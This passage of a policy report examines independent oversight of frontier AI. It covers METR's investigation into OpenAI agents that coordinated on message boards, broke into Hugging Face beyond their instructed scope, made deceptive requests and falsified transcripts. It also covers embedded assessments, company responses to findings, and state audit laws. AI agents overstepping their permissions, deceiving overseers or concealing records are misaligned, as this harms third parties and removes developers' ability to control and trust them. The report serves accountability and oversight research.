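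Scale mattered too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. Agents passed on their notes before their time ran out, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. An evaluator who tests a single copy of a model can't observe these group effects.

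Access also let the investigators rule out vague instructions as an explanation for the attack. They saw the agents' instructions, which clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness, and the chains of thought show that many agents understood this limit. Hugging Face, from its side, might have struggled to tell an agent that thought it had permission from one that knew it did not.

METR got some of its context from conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. METR could not pursue this because the effects of training were out of scope, but OpenAI's report later gave a similar explanation.

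### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable and the answer was yes, though it also shifts some attention from the model to the test.

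OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

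The investigation at OpenAI was narrower than the fuller kind METR had earlier described. According to The Decoder, investigators in a fuller inquiry would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, judge whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the causes, and consider whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and saw narrower investigations as a way to give the public basic facts sooner.

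Even within the agreed scope, METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to rely on OpenAI to supply the data they requested. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had probably gained enough control to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the record in any important way but can't rule it out.

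The three investigators had six days, which was too little time to read all the transcripts themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

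Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no specific case of lying but is not confident that it would have caught one.

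These problems affect some findings more than others. METR counted messages mostly with simple searches, and it used sampling to test how complete its transcripts were. Its findings on how many agents joined the attack and what reasons they gave depend much more on a model's classifications. Claims that something was rare are the weakest, because a model biased in favour of the agents it is reading about might overlook deception. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

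### How independent were they?

OpenAI chose whom to invite, set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. As usual, METR took no payment, but it needed OpenAI's models to process the transcripts and accepted free use of them, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the front of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this statement themselves, but it helps because they can hold METR to it.

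OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and edits for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

An evaluator that refuses a company's fees still depends on the company for access, because it needs another invitation if it wants to investigate the next incident. METR's published findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI's influence had limits. But readers can't tell which sentences METR would have written more harshly if OpenAI had been legally required to let it in.

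### GovAI's plan for embedded assessments

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a proposal in September for making such access routine. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. They set out seven questions that any such arrangement has to answer. The OpenAI investigation fell well short of their recommendations on most of them:

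| Design question | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as employees who do similar work | Data supplied on request, and talks with nine researchers |
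| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six days over three visits |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | After the incident, by invitation |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Terms agreed on 29 July, after the incident |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact | One detailed report, with a broad right to redact |
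| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | The developer's remedies were out of scope |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, without deceiving people or gaming its tests. Charnock and colleagues chose the three areas in the first row because they are central to the risks of a developer's own use of AI and outsiders can hardly examine them without working inside the developer. They would like later assessments to cover other areas, including the protection of model weights. An embedded evaluator could then check a claim to meet RAND's SL3 against the developer's records.

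The recommendation on monitoring includes checking whether staff review alerts and pass them to the right people, which is where OpenAI's response failed in May and June. An embedded evaluator who saw those alerts might have asked why nobody senior knew about the message board. She might also have missed the alerts' importance, as OpenAI's employees did, but she would have had fewer competing duties and a separate way to report to OpenAI's board.

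When evaluators work on site, a developer can let them examine very sensitive material without sending it anywhere, and they can follow up surprising findings immediately. Checking details is harder after they leave. In several footnotes to its report, METR says the investigators could not confirm a detail because they had written it up after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the transcripts stayed.

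Quarterly reports would mainly inform the public and be too slow to stop an incident like this one, in which the agents set up their main message board on 8 July and had lost access to Hugging Face by 13 July. Faster action would depend on the escalation procedure. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish the recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress.

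GovAI proposes that, as embedded assessments mature, evaluators should take particularly serious concerns to government when these other mechanisms have failed. Until then, complaints would go no further than the developer's own governance structure. That may be enough when a warning has got lost inside the company, but it offers less protection when senior managers have heard the warning and decided to carry on.

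Charnock and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks for developers, which include the risk of leaked trade secrets, damaging discoveries and lost staff time. They suggest precautions such as supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take off site. These are sensible, but they can weaken an assessment if developers apply them strictly. Employees may speak less freely to a supervised evaluator, and an evaluator who can't take notes off site has trouble defending her conclusions later. To address this, GovAI says developers should have to explain any refusal of access, and evaluators should keep editorial control and say whether redactions affected their conclusions.

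Under the proposal to make assessments continuous, evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months would understand its systems much better than visitors, but they might also come to share its assumptions. Rotating staff or using more than one evaluation organisation would reduce this problem, though the evaluators would then be somewhat less familiar with the systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several organisations when one alone lacks the necessary expertise, which might also help with independence.

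They point out that on-site inspection is already normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders can work inside sensitive facilities without ruining the business. It is weaker evidence that they can be independent, because the American inspectors they cite enter under federal law, while an embedded evaluator at an AI company enters by agreement with the company.

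### Embedded work so far

METR had taken part in both embedded assessments that GovAI could describe in September. The first was a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the investigation at OpenAI.

Neither assessment was continuous, but the pilot is closer to what GovAI wants because it was a search for weaknesses before they had caused a known incident. However, one person examined a subset of one company's monitoring, and the several flaws found in three weeks are little indication of how many remained.

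In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for a credible assessment.

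Anthropic also plans to let in staff from Accenture, which could supply far more people than METR. METR sent one person to Anthropic and two to OpenAI. But Accenture does business with Anthropic, so it has a commercial reason to keep good relations with the company. GovAI's recommended terms on evaluator independence would need to cover that relationship, and readers of any Accenture report should know about it.

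## Whether developers and governments act on outside findings

Better access helps evaluators find problems, but it doesn't make anyone fix them. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They searched the public record for responses to outside findings about frontier models. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86.0%) had no adequate response on record from the company.

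That figure is the share of warnings for which an outsider can't find a good public answer. The share that companies ignored could be very different.

### From 449 reports to 179 findings

The reports came from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, which published them between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and colleagues extracted the separate findings from each report, about 2.5 on average, and then filtered them:

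| Stage | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Published third-party evaluations of frontier AI |
| Findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance |
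| No adequate response | 154 | Findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response |

The first filter removed more than 80% of the findings. A finding had to be empirical, so an argument that a developer should be more careful would not count. It also had to concern a model or developer that readers could identify, so that there was someone to follow up with. RAND's 2024 trial would have failed this second condition because RAND did not name the two models it used.

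The Belfer Center study used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. This is a fair choice, because a company can hardly dismiss a danger listed in its own policy as an outsider's concern. But it excludes dangers that the frameworks omit, probably including those in CSIS's findings on escalation.

The frameworks also differ in how much they commit companies to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a team at SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess the commitments in twelve of them. A framework can therefore help a researcher recognise a hazard without specifying what its developer should do when an outsider reports one.

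The 86% applies only to the findings that passed both filters. The 154 unanswered findings are about 14% of the original 1,120, most of which were not warnings that called for a response.

### What counts as a response

In the Belfer Center study, a response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

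SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is too recent for the study, shows how demanding the study's definition is. After SecureBio reported that an early variant had weak refusals, OpenAI supplied a corrected one. SecureBio's public report describes the change, but the study would count it only if OpenAI had also documented it and credited the finding.

METR's discovery of falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had a less satisfactory outcome. OpenAI's statement that the attempts it observed did not affect its final logs may be true, but it describes no mitigation. (These two cases are illustrations chosen here, not the study's own examples.)

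The definition does not account for valid rebuttals. A developer might show that an evaluator had made a mistake, or explain why an existing safeguard already covered the problem. Neither would be a new mitigation, so a strict reading would group a convincing public answer with silence. The 154 may therefore include findings that needed no fix, as well as findings that got a vague or inadequate fix.

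Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a mitigation is "proportionate", and researchers may miss a credit in a long system card. But for the share without an adequate response to fall below half, at least 65 of the 154 classifications, or 42%, would have to be wrong. If 10% were wrong, the share would still be about 77%. The main doubt about the 86% figure is what it measures, which more careful coding would not resolve.

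### How much could companies be fixing silently?

The study found documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. That share depends on how often companies respond and on how often they document their responses:

documented share = r × d

where r is the share of findings that received a specific and proportionate response, and d is the share of those responses that the company documented with credit. The study measured the product, 0.14, but neither r nor d. The table shows what different values of d would imply. (The calculation is an illustration and assumes that the study classified every finding correctly.)

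| Responses that companies document (d) | Findings that got a response (r) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 14% | 100% |

If companies acted on most of these findings, they documented fewer than about 28% of their responses in the way the study required.

Developers may act on outside findings without publishing them. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. It also said that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A developer may fix a fault found in an early version before release and see no reason to mention a problem that customers never encountered. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research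 Institute, described this routine to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the decision on release.

Developers also influence what evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in its evidence on testing before release, recorded an arrangement that let evaluators publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Published reports may therefore omit findings that developers handled well in private, which would make companies look less responsive than they are.

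Security is another reason developers may not disclose how they responded to a finding, since a detailed account of how they closed one gap can help an attacker look for the next. This justifies leaving out technical details, but a developer could still say that it had received a finding, acted on it and retested the model.

There are also reasons to doubt that silent fixes explain most of the gap. A company that has repaired a fault usually benefits from saying so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists transparency and trust among the company's reasons for inviting outside experts, and publicly crediting those experts for a repair would serve both aims. Some developers already publish embarrassing results in their system cards, so embarrassment alone doesn't explain why they would hide repairs.

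Casper and colleagues report limited public evidence that developers consistently respond "attributably and verifiably", and their evidence supports that conclusion. It would also support telling a legislator that the public can't currently rely on developers to show what they did about a warning, but not that companies ignored 86% of warnings.

The 25 documented responses should also be read with some caution. A company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work, or one that blocks the evaluator's exact method but not a small variation of it. Unless someone repeats the test, a documented response shows only that the company tried to fix the problem.

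Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny. He worked on RAND's checklist for open-weight models and co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which warns that limited access, information and time can make external evaluations less rigorous. That record is a reason to look closely at the definition of a response behind the Belfer figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. A looser definition would have produced a lower headline figure.

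### Records that would settle the question

To measure r directly, a researcher would need to know when the developer learned of each finding, what it decided, what it changed, and whether the fault remained. Developers hold most of this information.

Researchers often publish a finding without notifying the company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Some of the 154 findings may therefore have gone unanswered because nobody at the company had read them. This is a poor excuse when the finding comes from a government institute, but a more reasonable one when it comes from an obscure academic paper.

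Whether a developer acts on a finding probably depends partly on its relationship with the evaluator. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, separates "second-party" evaluators, who work under contract to the developer, from independent "third-party" ones. In the rest of this report, "third-party" covers both. A contractor usually has a contact at the company. An independent researcher may have only a public email address to write to, but is freer to publish if nobody replies. A response rate for each group would show whether companies neglect outside findings in general or mainly those they did not ask for.

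Longpre and Appel propose a standard flaw report and a central organisation, the Disclosure Coordination Center, that would send each report to every developer it concerns. If the reports also carried dates and reference numbers, a developer could cite the number when it announced a fix. Researchers could then see which finding each safeguard addressed, and the number would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

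To find out whether a fix worked, researchers need results from before and after it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely evaluate a model both before and after safety mitigations, and that the results they report are often too vague to inform policy. It recommends requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what is disclosed to the public. That would let officials check a sensitive fix without publishing its details.

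Without waiting for new rules, outsiders could ask the evaluators behind the 154 findings whether the company contacted them and let them retest. They could also repeat the original tests on current models where the tests are public. If most of the faults had disappeared, silent repair would look much more likely. A better score would not prove that the finding had prompted a repair, since a newer model may differ for other reasons or may recognise a test that has been public for years. A fault that remained would be stronger evidence, because a silent repair could not explain it.

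Developers can't fully fix some of the problems that outsiders find in open-weight models, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In these cases, the most useful response has to come before release, when outsiders may not have published any findings yet.

### What governments did

The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action. The company figures cover only the 179 findings that met the significant-risk criteria, so comparing the two rates does not show whether governments or companies did better.

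Tracing a policy to outside findings is at least as hard as tracing a company's decision to them. A minister may read ten evaluations, talk to several developers and then propose a rule without citing any of them, so the 19% may understate how much outside findings influence officials. Orders and laws leave a public record, which makes binding action harder to miss and the single case firmer evidence than the 40.

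This measure still doesn't fairly show how seriously governments took the findings, because for most of the period few of them had the legal power to make a developer change a model. Governments could also act usefully without that power. After the study's cut-off, for example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning in response to AISI's Zero Energy result. The warning did not bind OpenAI, but it gave British firms a reason to review their defences.

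The American government now publishes less of its own testing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the small Commerce Department centre that assesses new models had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

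If government evaluators stop publishing, a study like Belfer's will have fewer findings to count. The documented response rate could rise if the missing findings were ones that companies would have left unanswered. Anyone who repeats the study should therefore report the number of findings along with the response rate.

Pressure on OpenAI has grown since August. California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit doesn't bind anyone until a court rules or the parties settle, but it can force a company to answer questions, which an evaluator cannot do.

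OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will also see records of past interventions, which could show what OpenAI did about earlier problems. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

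Outside researchers can influence a developer without leaving much public evidence. Goodfire's researchers, for example, will help debug models during training. Goodfire will also publish, but the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own staff. Its advice might change a model within days and leave little trace in a system card. A study that counted only public responses crediting outside researchers could therefore miss much of the most effective outside work.

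### Duties in other industries

Companies in older industries often have to respond to safety findings. Casper and colleagues compare the accountability structures of AI evaluation organisations with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies' responses more consistent.

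US federal rules show what such mechanisms look like in practice. (The examples in this table are chosen here and are not taken from the study.)

| Sector | Duty after a finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall of food likely to cause serious harm if the company won't recall it voluntarily | The FDA checks whether the recall is working |
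| Drugs | After a warning letter, the FDA expects a written account of corrections within 15 working days | The FDA can inspect again, and closes the case once it has verified the corrections |
| Nuclear energy | The plant's operator generally has to explain a violation's cause, its corrective steps and when it will comply | Government inspectors based at the plant can check |
| Cars | The manufacturer must tell owners about a safety defect and remedy it free of charge | The manufacturer reports regularly on how many vehicles it has repaired |
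| Finance | An auditing firm has 12 months to fix faults in quality control that its regulator has found | The regulator publishes the criticisms if the firm fails to fix them |

AI evaluators generally lack these powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Its contributors include staff of UL Solutions, which sells safety testing and might gain from a larger audit market, but readers can check the comparison without relying on them.

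The comparison is less damning than it looks, because most of the duties in the table arise from a regulator's findings. Carmakers, for example, don't have to reply to every academic paper about their brakes. The Belfer collection includes academic studies as well as work by government institutes, so some of its findings would not have triggered a formal duty in the other industries either. A response rate for government findings alone would allow a closer comparison.

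Regulators in those industries can also usually point to a standard that the company has broken, such as a record-keeping rule that a drug factory either followed or didn't. With AI, the evaluator and the developer may disagree about whether a test result shows a dangerous fault at all, and someone would have to settle that before a duty to repair could apply.

A duty to reply is easier to impose, and the US Department of Transportation already has one. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must give reasons for a refusal. The exchange is public. An AI developer under a similar duty could still reject a finding it thought was wrong, but it would have to explain why,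 so researchers could tell a reasoned refusal from neglect.

The regulator of auditing firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for a year, and the firm can avoid public embarrassment by fixing the problem to the regulator's satisfaction in that time. An AI evaluator could use the same incentive for sensitive flaws, but with a much shorter deadline, because a developer may replace the model within a year. The evaluator would need the right to retest the model and to publish its findings if the developer had done nothing.

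## Laws and proposals for independent audits

An evaluator can negotiate the right to retest a model or publish its findings, but only a law can give that right to every evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American state law on frontier AI safety, gives evaluators no such right. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish their safety practices, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check them.

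### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside assessors were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

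*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the problem the law is meant to solve as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The law lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned.

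Carnegie's authors write that dangers that had been hypothetical were documented during the law's first year. Models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

SB 53 may not require developers to report all safety incidents. As enacted, it covers four kinds of critical incident. The first two are theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the deception category could have applied, and OpenAI itself would have had to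 decide whether it did.

Singer and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely. They argue that early decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape California's approach for years.

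Carnegie's paper says the "trust but verify" approach empowers government to verify what developers claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, which leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection seems right, because the state can punish a false statement only after finding out that it is false. The law also holds developers to their own frameworks but lets them weaken those frameworks if they publish the change and a justification.

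Carnegie's authors are well informed but not detached. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the 2025 report that inspired SB 53. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these moves, and its criticisms of SB 53 suggest that the authors were not simply trying to defend the law.

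### Which laws require an audit

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the later bill SB 53 as much narrower.

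In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell these audits. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and anyone who was responsible for something at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-recognised "independent verification organisations".

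New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

An annual audit of a particular model could be out of date before the auditor published it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The rules on who can stop a release change more slowly, so an annual audit of those would stay useful for longer.

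The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign an accompanying voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

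The American federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the executives' support for self-regulation with the bills Newsom was considering that week.

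Newsom had already ordered a review of California's rules. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had defeated security protocols, sometimes by working together. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results in November. The review recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

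| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Access | Who sees the results | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | The developer | Outsiders have no right of access | The public sees summaries; the state gets incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | The developer | Outsiders have no right of access | The public sees the framework; the state gets incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
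| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed) | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Set by contract | The client | Recommended repairs; possibly less legal liability |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission's AI Office can also test | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | The AI Office, mostly in confidence | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
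| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |
| California's November recommendations (not law) | Licensed verification organisations | Enough for continuing assessment | State regulators, without redactions | Emergency shutdown if a catastrophe is imminent |

Of the measures in the table already in force, only the EU's gives a public body the legal right to test a model itself. Illinois's audits could partly make up for the lack of such a right in the United States, but how much they reveal will depend on what auditors can see and whether the state receives their full findings.

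UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, drawing on Anadolu Agency, reports that California's recommendations would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

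The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This would get reports of known incidents to officials sooner, but it would not help when a developer overlooks warning signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

All of this needs legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly once in office. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

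### Four levels of assurance

AVERI also led the most detailed proposal for what such audits should contain. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines them as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal counts any system within a year of the state of the art as frontier AI, so it would cover companies well beyond the two or three leaders.

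Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm without going on sale, as happened six months later in the Hugging Face breach.

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, whereas RAND's security levels rate a developer's defences. A developer with excellent defences could still receive a low-assurance audit if the auditor had seen little evidence of them.

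| Level | What the auditor has to see | What the audit can cover | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
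| AAL-3 | Enough to replace more of the remaining assumptions with evidence | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

The evidence could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Auditors would ask for more of it at higher assurance levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, so recommending it for all developers would mainly raise weaker ones to a standard that some companies already meet.

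Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. (This example and its numbers are illustrations, not part of the proposal.) At AAL-1, the developer gives the auditor a description of its monitoring system and a list of recent agent runs. She picks 300 runs at random and finds monitoring records for all of them. If 1% of the runs on the list had been unmonitored, the chance of a clean sample would have been

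0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

She can therefore be fairly confident that the developer monitored at least about 99% of the runs on its list. She could also have some test agents break the rules and count how many set off an alert.

But the developer wrote the list. METR faced this problem at OpenAI, and would not have found that transcripts were missing if it hadn't also had the agents' message board. An AAL-1 auditor may have nothing to compare the list with, in which case she should state in her report that she relied on the company for it.

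At AAL-4, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that the developer deliberately left a whole computing cluster off the list. One way to check is to compare the list with the company's use of computing power. If 100,000 chips were busy and the listed runs account for 97,000 of them, she has to find out what the other 3,000 were doing. They may have been training a model, serving customers or running many unmonitored agents. She would also need evidence that the chip records were genuine, perhaps from meters that the developer could not alter. These difficulties help explain why the proposal calls this level infeasible for now.

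A claim about a model's inclinations would be even harder to verify. An auditor can count chips, but nobody can yet list everything a model might do in an unfamiliar situation, so even an auditor with complete access might be unable to tell whether the claim was true.

The proposal is also meant to keep audits up to date. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they changed. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, re-examine the company after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily.

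Employers of contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, including UL Solutions, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, might gain from a larger audit market. To address auditors' conflicts of interest more generally, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

### Proposals in Washington and London

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a classified federal test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers that take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for which models are covered and decides which models meet it.

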